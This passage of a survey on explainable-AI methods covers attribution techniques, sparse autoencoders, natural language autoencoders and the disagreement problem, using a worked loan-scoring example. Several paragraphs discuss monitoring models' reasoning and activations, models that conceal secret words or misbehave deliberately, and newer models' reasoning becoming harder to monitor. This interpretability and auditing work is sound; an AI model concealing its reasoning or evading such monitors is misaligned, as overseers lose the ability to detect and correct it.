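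Larger features make the explanation easier to read. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each sentence of the documents supplied to a language model as a feature. It deletes random sets of sentences, measures how probable the model's original answer remains, and fits a linear model with few terms, much as LIME does. This can show which passage an answer depended on, but someone still has to read the passage to check whether it supports the answer.

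If the answer comes from what the model learned in training, no passage in the prompt will explain it. Training-data attribution looks for the examples responsible. One approach, influence functions, estimates how the loss on an answer would change if one training example had slightly more weight:

influence = − g(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative result means the example made the answer more likely. For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so programs have to approximate it. Moshkovitz and colleagues found data attribution in only 2% of the papers they analysed.

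### Dictionaries, graphs and written reasoning

Other tools start from activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

minimise ‖h − Σ a(k)·d(k)‖² + λ · Σ |a(k)|

The penalty sets most of the weights a(k) to zero. Ideally, each direction d(k) then stands for one concept, such as legal language or a mention of rabbits. The dictionary comes without labels, so a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate a direction and guess what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this labelling as the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

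Attribution graphs link such directions across layers, from the input tokens to the output, and a number on each link gives its direct effect. Anthropic used them to study how its model Claude Haiku 3.5 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model's activations contained candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" before it wrote the second line. To get the numbers, researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable imitation, so a graph has the same weakness as any surrogate model.

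Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can be read without extra computation. But as Madsen and colleagues point out, it can give a plausible reason that is unrelated to the computation behind the answer. Written reasoning may also be getting less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

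### Translating activity into text

The newest tools turn activations into words. The simplest is a lens, a fixed linear map that produces a list of related words for each activation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one by discarding groups of activations whose gradients gave poor results. *Activation oracles* answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a program inserts the activations into a prompt in place of ordinary tokens, next to a question in plain language.

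A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the language model. The first receives one activation and writes a description of it, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close match:

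quality = 1 − average ‖h − rebuilt h‖² / variance of h

This has the same form as a global surrogate's fidelity. After some preliminary training on summaries, it started at 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require a description to be true. For a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA's description may include a king whom the text never names and still help to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the themes more trustworthy than the details, and trusted a claim more if it recurred over neighbouring tokens. They also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's output. In the description for the rabbit couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits, then pushed the model's activation in the corresponding direction. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

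NLAs helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model switched to it, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. It is hard to see what anyone would have thought to ask an activation oracle here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that their oracles' scores changed by around 10% when they reworded a question, though they had trained the oracles with a very simple recipe.

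Another experiment compared NLAs with SAEs as tools for an AI agent that had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. With an NLA, agents could find the cause without access to the training data, while SAEs gave no reliable help in any set-up. However, the result depends on the layer the NLA is trained on, and explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention the underlying cause at all.

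*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well the model Qwen3-8B could infer writers' age groups and native languages, and the period of old books. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of a few activations than when given the text itself. This suggests that the activations contain information missing from the model's direct answers. However, the NLA is itself a language model, so it might be making some of the inferences, although it processes only one activation at a time. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs recovered the secret word from most of the models trained to conceal one. In a test for broader misalignment, they did better than a method that uses only outputs but worse than the best methods for comparing two models.

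### Where these tools stand at the end of 2026

Research on model internals had overtaken research on feature attribution before NLAs appeared. Of the 2023 and 2024 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, including SAEs, and 18% with feature attribution.

Since then, two leading groups have given up complete explanation as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms by breaking them into interpretable parts, and now gives priority to safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. This work includes catching misaligned behaviour that a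 model's written reasoning doesn't reveal and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey considers it more urgent now to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less and less of its internal processing.

SAEs remain in use, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, were still developing a new version in June.

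Madsen and colleagues instead build the explanation into the model. Their model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through a layer linked to more than 33,000 named concepts. Each output score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. On average, the model's benchmark results come within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Only the last step is easy to read, though, because a large neural network still determines which concepts are active.

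As with tables, the bank's access to the model limits which methods it can use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released NLAs for several open models, so a bank that runs one of these models could try the NLA for it. If the bank rents a closed model, it can read whatever reasoning the vendor shows, and it can use context attribution if the vendor returns token probabilities.

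## Why do new methods keep appearing?

Some new methods are needed because models and data vary. For example, a heat map can show which parts of a photograph influenced a prediction, but a table of loan data needs a different method, such as TreeSHAP if the model is tree-based. But researchers also keep adding methods for jobs that older methods already do.

### New models and new data

New kinds of model prompt new methods. For example, *BayesGrad* (2018) applied gradients and SmoothGrad, which researchers had developed on images, to neural networks for graphs. The mix of methods also depends on which models people study. Moshkovitz and colleagues extended their survey of explainability papers to two 2025 conferences. At ACL, a language conference, 27% of these papers dealt mainly with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, and 9% with feature attribution.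 At CVPR, a computer vision conference, the shares were 8% and 23%.

Data that changes over time also creates a need for new methods. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, points out that most standard methods assume the model won't change after training. If a bank retrains its loan model every month, a counterfactual explanation from January, such as the higher income at which an applicant would be approved, may be wrong by March.

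A new architecture doesn't always call for a new method, though, since plain gradients and Integrated Gradients carried over to transformers.

### Different audiences

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) repeats Lipton's 2018 point that different stakeholders need different properties from an explanation, and that no single post-hoc method has them all. Some evidence suggests that audiences also differ in what they prefer. Stefanowski describes an online survey in which 148 people picked the best explanations of animal photographs from three methods. A network built around typical image parts (ProtoPNet) came first overall, ahead of a method that searches for concepts (ACE) and of RISE. But its lead came from people who had used XAI methods before, while people who had never used them preferred ACE.

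Researchers rarely test new explanation methods on the audiences they are meant for, which suggests that those audiences' needs are not the main reason new methods appear. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) covers 18,254 papers with XAI terms in the title or abstract. Only 253 also contained phrases such as "user evaluation", and 128 of those reported a study with people, which is 0.7% of the total. This is a low estimate, because a paper can include a user study without using one of those phrases in its abstract, but Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. The studies they found were often weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

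### A chain of repairs

Many methods are developed to fix problems with earlier ones. One series of fixes starts with *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which used plain gradients to mark the pixels that matter for an image's class.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation, where gradients are zero because the output is flat. Three months later, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) dealt with a different problem with plain gradients, their noisy appearance. Smilkov and colleagues compared images that a person couldn't tell apart and found that the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated sharply between them. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of an image smooths out these fluctuations, but they admitted they couldn't tell in advance whether the noise was a flaw in the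 gradient maps or a true picture of how the network works.

Integrated Gradients had its own defect, which was that it compared each input with a single baseline. Suppose a medical model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline is zero, a blood sugar of zero gets an attribution of zero, even though that level would be fatal. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) introduced Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines from the training data.

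The credit example shows how much each repair changes the answer. Expected Gradients averages the Integrated Gradients attributions over several baselines, here the bank's four kinds of past applicant. The attributions to income and years in the job, in that order, are (3, 2) for a baseline applicant with neither, (5, 0) for one with only years, (0, 3) for one with only income and (0, 0) for one with both. Their average is (2, 1.25).

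| Method | Defect it addresses | Income | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | | 5 | 6 |
| SmoothGrad (σ = 0.2) | noisy maps | 5.12 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | saturation | 3 | 2 |
| Expected Gradients | dependence on one baseline | 2 | 1.25 |

Most repairs bring a new problem. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines alternatives to the black image as a baseline. The image farthest from the original doesn't hide any pixels, but it contains too much information about the original to represent missing information well. A blurred copy favours fine detail, and random noise can match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many noise images reduces that risk but requires choosing a noise distribution, so it may have "simply postponed the problem".

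*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) proposed a competing fix that doesn't require choosing a baseline. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) found that Expected Gradients often assigns too much importance to irrelevant background, and proposed another method.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) lists nine earlier variants of Integrated Gradients and adds another. It replaces the baseline image with a reference prediction that gives every class equal probability. The method changes the image step by step to move the model's prediction towards that reference, and adds up the gradients along the way. Users no longer have to choose a baseline image, but the method has new settings, such as limits on how far the prediction and the image may move in one step. In tests on six image networks, FRInGe was clearly better on one metric and only competitive on the others.

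### Free choices, and the same method twice

Researchers can also create new methods without finding a defect in existing ones. Removal-based methods involve three choices (removal, measurement and summary), so five options for each would give 125 combinations. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new approaches for their experiments by mixing existing options. They conclude that the differences between methods often amount to "minor, interchangeable design choices". Integrated Gradients can be varied in a similar way, since each path from the baseline to the input gives another method.

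With so much freedom, people also develop the same or similar methods separately. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) calls it remarkable that so many researchers developed methods from one principle somewhat independently. Integrated Gradients matches a cost-sharing rule that the economists Aumann and Shapley published in 1974, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. The formula that Sarpong and Commey give for GradientSHAP is the formula for Expected Gradients. They also note that one version of LRP equals gradient times input on some simple networks. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) fits fourteen methods into one mathematical framework.

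A new method can let people do something they couldn't do before, even if it shares a formula or framework with older methods. TreeSHAP made it practical to compute an already defined quantity for large tree ensembles. Erion and colleagues wanted to use attributions while training a model, to push it towards relying on sensible features. Integrated Gradients can make training up to 30 times slower, while Expected Gradients needs as little as one extra gradient per training step. The name GradientSHAP, by contrast, gives someone who already has Expected Gradients another term to look up but no new capability.

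Variants that return different numbers for the same kind of model are harder to judge. The version of SmoothGrad that multiplies by the input is close to Expected Gradients with random noise around the input as its baseline. The two differ in what they multiply the gradient by and in where they compute it along the path from baseline to input. Having both is useful only if someone can say which question each one answers, and a smoother picture doesn't show that.

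### Weak methods rarely disappear

People usually stop using a weak prediction model because it does badly on test data with known answers. Explanations seldom have known answers, so weak explanation methods are harder to rule out this way. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) notes that ground-truth explanations are hard to obtain in many settings, and presents a new method that doesn't need them.

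Without known correct explanations to compare against, researchers have evaluated methods by other standards. Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by eye, on a random sample of 200 images. Sundararajan and colleagues considered experimental tests but found none that could show whether a poor result came from a bad attribution method, a badly behaved model, or the side effects of altering the image, so they turned to axioms instead.

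Judging explanations by eye can favour the wrong method. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network that recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. The images had been altered so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the digit, and the network relied heavily on that corner. Expected Gradients correctly marked the corner, but an edge detector, which does not use the network at all, traced the digit neatly and looked like the better explanation.

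Researchers can still rule out some methods. The paper on fourteen attribution methods cites a proof that guided backpropagation and an older relative, Deconvnet, essentially reconstruct parts of the input, which is unrelated to the model's decision. Guided backpropagation also failed the randomisation check, which is consistent with the proof. Other researchers build test data with known answers, as in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026).

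A new method doesn't have to beat old ones on every metric. According to Stefanowski, papers that introduce a counterfactual method generally show that it does better on selected metrics, and many of these metrics conflict. For example, the smallest change to an applicant's data that would reverse a decision may describe an implausible person, while a plausible person may require a larger change. One method can therefore do better on the size of the change and another on plausibility, and both stay in use.

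### A survey of 617 papers

The best evidence on what XAI researchers publish comes from a position paper that Moshkovitz and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They surveyed papers from ICML and two similar conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR:

1. They searched abstracts for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable".
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept the papers that were mainly about explaining machine-learning models. This left 617 papers, which they date to 2023 and 2024, although their results table also includes ICLR 2025.
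3. The same model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper.

| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Compare with existing methods | 74% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Propose a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Give a formal definition of the goal | 11% |
| Include a user study | 11% |

The language model's answers matched the researchers' own 88% of the time, but only 25 randomly chosen questions were checked, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for the small percentages. If the model wrongly marked one paper in nine as having a user study, the result would be 11% even if no paper had one. The 77% figure for new methods is safer, because errors of that size would still leave a large majority. The share of new methods was also similar across conferences, between 75%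 and 80% at each, though a consistent mistake by the model could produce the same pattern.

The survey also covers more than post-hoc explanation. The language model classified only about a quarter of the papers as work mainly on post-hoc methods, and about half as work on models designed to be interpretable. Its labels are based on what the papers claimed, whether or not the claims were true. The survey also doesn't compare the field with others, so 77% may be normal for machine learning, where most researchers build things.

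The 11% for user studies is far above the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues found. The two surveys cover different papers, and using a model to answer questions about each paper can reveal user studies that a search of titles and abstracts misses. The 2025 vision and language conferences had higher shares, 19% and 20%. User studies are a minority in all these figures, but the figures vary too much to support a precise number.

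### Should goals come before methods?

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has wrongly developed methods before agreeing on what an explanation should achieve. A method with no stated goal has no test that it could fail. Results from different papers then can't build on each other, and each new method joins the older ones instead of replacing them. They cite the width of LIME's neighbourhood, which users must choose although nobody has specified what it should control. They don't want to stop the development of methods, and they exempt research that studies the inside of models for scientific understanding.

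They also answer three objections. One is that many existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on, so it may be better to drop them and try others. They reply that foundations can be clear goals and tests for future methods rather than theorems about old ones. This seems a good answer, since deciding which methods to drop also requires a test.

Another objection is that quick methods help people now. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, about three quarters said that explanations had helped at least moderately. The reply is that basic principles could bring larger and more lasting gains. That may be true, but it is no reason to withhold a useful tool today.

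One objection is that deep learning succeeded before anyone could explain why, so agreement on explanations might also emerge from trial and error. A reply is that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved, and XAI has no such signal.

That claim is too strong, because some progress can be measured. Erion and colleagues tested attribution methods on synthetic data with 18 metrics. On one of them, random attributions scored 0.03, plain gradients 0.10, Integrated Gradients 3.67 and Expected Gradients 3.73. The improvement from plain gradients to Integrated Gradients is hard to dismiss, even though such metrics depend on how they simulate a missing feature. Expected Gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of the 18 metrics, but usually by less than 5%. Progress on TreeSHAP is even easier to measure, because everyone agrees which number the program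 should return and can time how long it takes. Testing methods on tasks can also expose failures. The position paper itself cites work in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at steering language models.

In each of these cases, someone chose a target before comparing the methods. So the examples contradict the claim that XAI has no signal of progress, but they support the advice to set goals first.

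Even a clear goal may not stop new methods from appearing. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold up counterfactual explanations as a good example because they have a precise objective, but Stefanowski finds many counterfactual algorithms and no single best one. Researchers have added further requirements, such as changing few features, leaving a person's age unchanged and staying close to realistic data. Choosing an algorithm means deciding how much each requirement matters, and a rejected loan applicant may well decide differently from the bank.

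## Why do methods disagree about the same prediction, and is one of them right?

A developer who runs several explanation methods on the same loan decision can get conflicting results, such as one that ranks income as the most important factor and another that ranks years in the job first. Researchers call this the disagreement problem, after a study by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

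### How often it happens

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

Nearly all of them (24) thought that the numbers from different methods weren't comparable, since LIME reports the coefficients of a fitted model and SHAP reports shares of the output. They compared the top five to ten features instead, along with their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures, of which the simplest is

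feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Three stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both. The remaining two compare how the methods order features that the user selects.

They then applied six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) to models for four datasets. Two of the datasets were tables. One was the German Credit data, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The other had seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, labeled with their risk level from COMPAS, a program that scores people's risk of reoffending. The third dataset contained news sentences, and the fourth contained photographs.

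For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some individuals, meaning the two methods tended to put the features in opposite orders. Feature agreement looked better, partly because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three. Two random lists would score 0.71 on average. Disagreement was generally stronger for the German Credit data, possibly because it has more features to rank.

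For the news sentences, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random lists would score about 0.02, so the methods had a little in common.

For photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether the features were regions of the picture or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

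Sampling noise can't explain most of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and for the defendants they computed the Shapley values from all 128 combinations of features. The disagreement in the tables also followed a pattern. Plain gradients matched SmoothGrad closely, and gradient times input matched Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

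Krishna and colleagues studied how people deal with such conflicts by showing 25 participants, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations for the same defendant. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was offered and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky because one purpose of an explanation is to reveal when a model does something unexpected.

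Fourteen participants had encountered disagreement between methods in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the disagreement. Only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The study's best-known figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or had no answer, therefore represents 12 of these 14 people.

### Five answers for one applicant

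The credit example has no sampling noise, and we know the whole formula, f = 2·x1 + 3·x1·x2². Five methods still give five different answers for the applicant who scores 5.

| Method | Income | Years | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5 | 6 | how steeply the score changes at the applicant's own values |
| Occlusion | 5 | 3 | how far the score falls if one feature drops to 0 |
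| LIME-style fit | 4 | 2 | the slopes of a linear fit to scores with features switched off |
| Shapley values | 3.5 | 1.5 | points added, averaged over both orders |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2 | average steepness as both features rise together from 0 |

Gradient times input isn't mistaken, even though a vote among the methods would put income first by four to one. Which feature matters more depends on the size of the change. If the applicant's years in the job fell by 0.01, the score would drop by about 0.06 points, compared with 0.05 for the same fall in income. If years fell to zero, the score would drop by 3 points, compared with 5 if income did.

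The disagreement between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients is harder to resolve, because both divide the same 5 points and differ only in the path they take from the baseline. Studying the model further cannot show which split is right, so someone has to choose the path.

The baseline can change the explanation more than the method does. Suppose the developer compares the applicant with someone who has no income but the same number of years in the job, so that the baseline for x2 is 1. The score is still 5, but Shapley values now give income 5 and years 0, because the two people don't differ in years.

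### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Shapley values also come in two versions, which differ in how they fill in the absent features. The marginal version draws those values from the data without regard to the features that are present. (This is the same as the interventional setting in TreeSHAP.) The conditional version draws them only from people who match the applicant on the features that are present:

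marginal: v(S) = average of f(applicant's values for S, other values from anyone)

conditional: v(S) = average of f over people with the applicant's values for S

In the bank's data, income and years in the job are independent, each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and neighbourhood wealth always equals income. The average score is 1.75, which leaves 3.25 points to explain.

| Version | Income | Years | Neighbourhood wealth |
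|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | 2.125 | 1.125 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

The conditional version gives 1 point to neighbourhood wealth, even though it doesn't appear in the formula. Someone who learns only that the applicant lives in a rich neighbourhood can infer a high income, so the expected score rises from 1.75 to 3.5. If income is already known, neighbourhood wealth adds nothing. The 1 point is the average over all the orders, and income gets the same amount because the two features carry the same information.

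For a regulator who wants to know whether the formula uses neighbourhood wealth, the marginal value of 0 is the better answer, and the conditional value of 1 could lead to a false accusation. However, marginal values are sensitive to how a model scores combinations of details that no real applicant has. The model f*, which adds the term 10·(x3 − x1) to f, has marginal values of −2.875 for income, 1.125 for years and 5 for neighbourhood wealth. Its conditional values are the same as f's, because the two models give every real applicant the same score. Conditional values therefore suit someone who wants to know what an applicant's details reveal about the score, whichever of the two models the bank uses.

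Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that the marginal and conditional versions can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated. They conclude that a Shapley value reported without its version is "underdetermined". For tree models on tables, they suggest reporting the marginal version by default and discussing the conditional one when features are closely linked. The conditional version is also harder to compute, since few or no past applicants will match this applicant on many features.

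### Eight methods as one kind of fit

Han and colleagues offer a general account of why methods disagree. They show that eight popular methods all approximate the model with a simple linear one, g, near the input:

choose g to minimise the average of loss(f, g) over a neighbourhood of the input

The methods differ in how they create the neighbourhood and in the loss, which measures how badly g fits.

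| Neighbourhood | Loss | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to each feature | squared error | C-LIME |
| Random noise added to each feature | gradient matching | SmoothGrad; plain gradients as the noise shrinks to zero |
| All features multiplied by one random number from 0 to 1 | gradient matching | Integrated Gradients; gradient times input as the number approaches 1 |
| Features switched on or off | squared error | LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, which favour different combinations |

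With gradient matching, the program picks the g whose gradient is closest on average to the model's gradient. A linear g has the same gradient everywhere, and the single value closest to a set of values, by squared error, is their mean, so the fit returns the model's average gradient. For the credit score, averaging along the line from zero to the applicant gives (3, 2), the same answer as Integrated Gradients.

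Krishna and colleagues' tables fit this account. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients. Each pair shares a row here. A developer shouldn't treat agreement between methods in the same row as two independent confirmations.

The account does not cover every method. Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation don't fit the framework, and neither does LRP.

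### Why no explanation fits everywhere

Han and colleagues use this framework to prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let G be the set of simple models allowed as explanations, and let d be the worst error of the best one:

d(f, G) = smallest possible value, over all g in G, of the largest loss(f, g) over all inputs

Take any explanation that fits the model well in its own neighbourhood. There is always another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. The proof is short:

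1. Search all possible inputs for the one where the explanation is furthest from the model.
2. The error there is at least d, because even the best simple model has an error of d somewhere.
3. Draw a line from the applicant to that input, and use the points on the line as the new neighbourhood.

The linear surrogate fitted earlier to the bank's four kinds of applicant, −0.75 + 3.5·income + 1.5·years, misses every score by 0.75. No linear formula has a smaller worst error on these four, so if loss is the size of the error, d is 0.75. The gradient at our applicant corresponds to the formula 5·income + 6·years − 6. This formula is exact for the applicant and nearly exact close by, but for someone with neither income nor years it gives −6 instead of 0.

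The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees that an explanation will fit badly in some neighbourhood, but that neighbourhood may be one nobody cares about. If the model is itself linear, d is zero and the problem disappears. Once a developer has chosen a neighbourhood and a loss, the best explanation is the one fitted to them.

Han and colleagues also tested this on a neural network that predicts life expectancy, checking how well each method identified unimportant features. When they replaced features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

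### A rule for choosing, and its limits

Han and colleagues propose a rule called model recovery for choosing among the eight methods. If the model is already as simple as the explanation, the method should be able to return the model itself.

Suppose another bank's score is 2·income + 3·years, and an applicant has income = 0.5 and years = 1. Plain gradients return the weights in the formula, (2, 3), so they pass. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values return each weight multiplied by the applicant's value, which gives (1, 3).

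For continuous features such as income, the rule favours SmoothGrad, plain gradients and C-LIME. It also allows Integrated Gradients and gradient times input if the developer leaves out the multiplication by the input. For yes-or-no features, it favours LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. None of the eight methods passes for features with several separate values, such as a person's number of children. Since a typical loan table contains all three types, the rule may favour different methods for different columns.

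The rule also assumes a particular purpose. An applicant who wants to know how many points came from income needs the 1, because 2 is the number of points a full unit of income would bring. In the main credit example, the rule favours plain gradients, which give (5, 6), but a developer can't use those numbers to divide up a score of 5. Model recovery is a sensible test for someone who wants the model's local formula, but it doesn't show that everyone should want that.

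### What the impossibility theorem proves

Another theorem, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), concerns what a person can infer about a model from certain attributions, even if all the methods agree. People often mistakenly cite it as proof that disagreement is unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of intuitive properties.

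The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if it treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose an applicant wants to know whether slightly more income would raise or lower the score. The applicant uses some rule to turn the income attribution into an answer, such as "if it is positive, the score will rise". Bilodeau and colleagues measure the rule by its specificity and its sensitivity. Here, these are the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models whose score rises, and the lowest over all models whose score falls. The theorem is that for every possible rule,

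specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss gets 0.5 for each behaviour, and these also add up to 1, so no rule is guaranteed to beat it. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours near the applicant, such as "the score changes with income" and "the score ignores income".

The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range the applicant is asking about, and the set of possible models must be flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and vary freely outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

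Two small models show why the theorem holds. Both use only income, and both are straight between the points in the table.

| Income | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, model A | 0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Score, model B | 0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

An applicant with an income of 0.8 would gain from a small raise under model A and lose from it under model B. With a baseline of zero, any complete method must give income an attribution of 2 under both models, so the attribution can't be used to tell them apart. The general proof works the same way. However the model behaves near the applicant, its behavior elsewhere can be chosen to give the attribution any value.

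SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on both of these models, but neither helps the applicant. So the theorem shows that agreement between two complete methods may be useless for a given purpose, not that methods must disagree. The inference fails in the neighbourhood the applicant asked about, whereas in Han and colleagues' result an explanation fails in some other neighbourhood.

The theorem's main limit is that it describes the worst case. Training might rarely produce a model like B, in which case the applicant's rule would usually work. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For a sample of inputs, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range to see how the output changed. They then tried to predict from the attributions which direction would raise the output and whether the feature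 mattered much near that input.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

SHAP's definition does not guarantee that its values predict the effect of a small change, but people use them this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which the researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result.

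They recommend defining the task exactly and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within a range δ, a program can try n random values in that range. If the model's slope never exceeds L, their formula for the chance of detecting a change of size ε is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 queries for a chance of over 90%.

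### Should the methods agree at all?

Sarpong and Commey reply to the disagreement problem that many of the methods people compare were never measuring the same thing. Plain gradients and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". Disagreement is informative, in their view, only if the methods share a baseline, a way of handling absent features, a path and a set of altered inputs. They propose four steps for investigating a conflict:

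1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as a probability, and use the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and the way they fill in absent features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with many more samples.
4. Report a real disagreement only if nothing in the first three steps accounts for the difference.

The steps would catch many cases where methods only seem to disagree. For instance, a developer might find that one program explains the probability of refusal while another explains its logarithm.

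But a conflict that remains after all four steps can still be harmless. In the credit example, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients explain the same score from the same zero baseline, without sampling error, and still give (3.5, 1.5) and (3, 2). They differ because they use different paths. Sarpong and Commey mention the path in their general principle but leave it out of the steps, so a developer who follows the steps should add a check for this.

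The reply defends the methods convincingly, but is less convincing about how people use them. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed wanted to know which features were most important, and read every method as a way to find out. "Important" can mean several things, and a bar chart of attributions doesn't show which meaning applies.

### Regions where methods agree

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) look for groups of inputs on which different methods agree. They trace disagreement to interactions and correlations between features. If a model has no interactions and the features are independent, the methods they study agree.

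One of their examples contains the term 3·x1·x2, where x2 is either +1 or −1 with equal chance. As with the model g earlier, the partial dependence curve for x1 is flat, while the individual curves rise or fall. If we split people by x2, the average within each group equals the individual effect, so the two methods agree.

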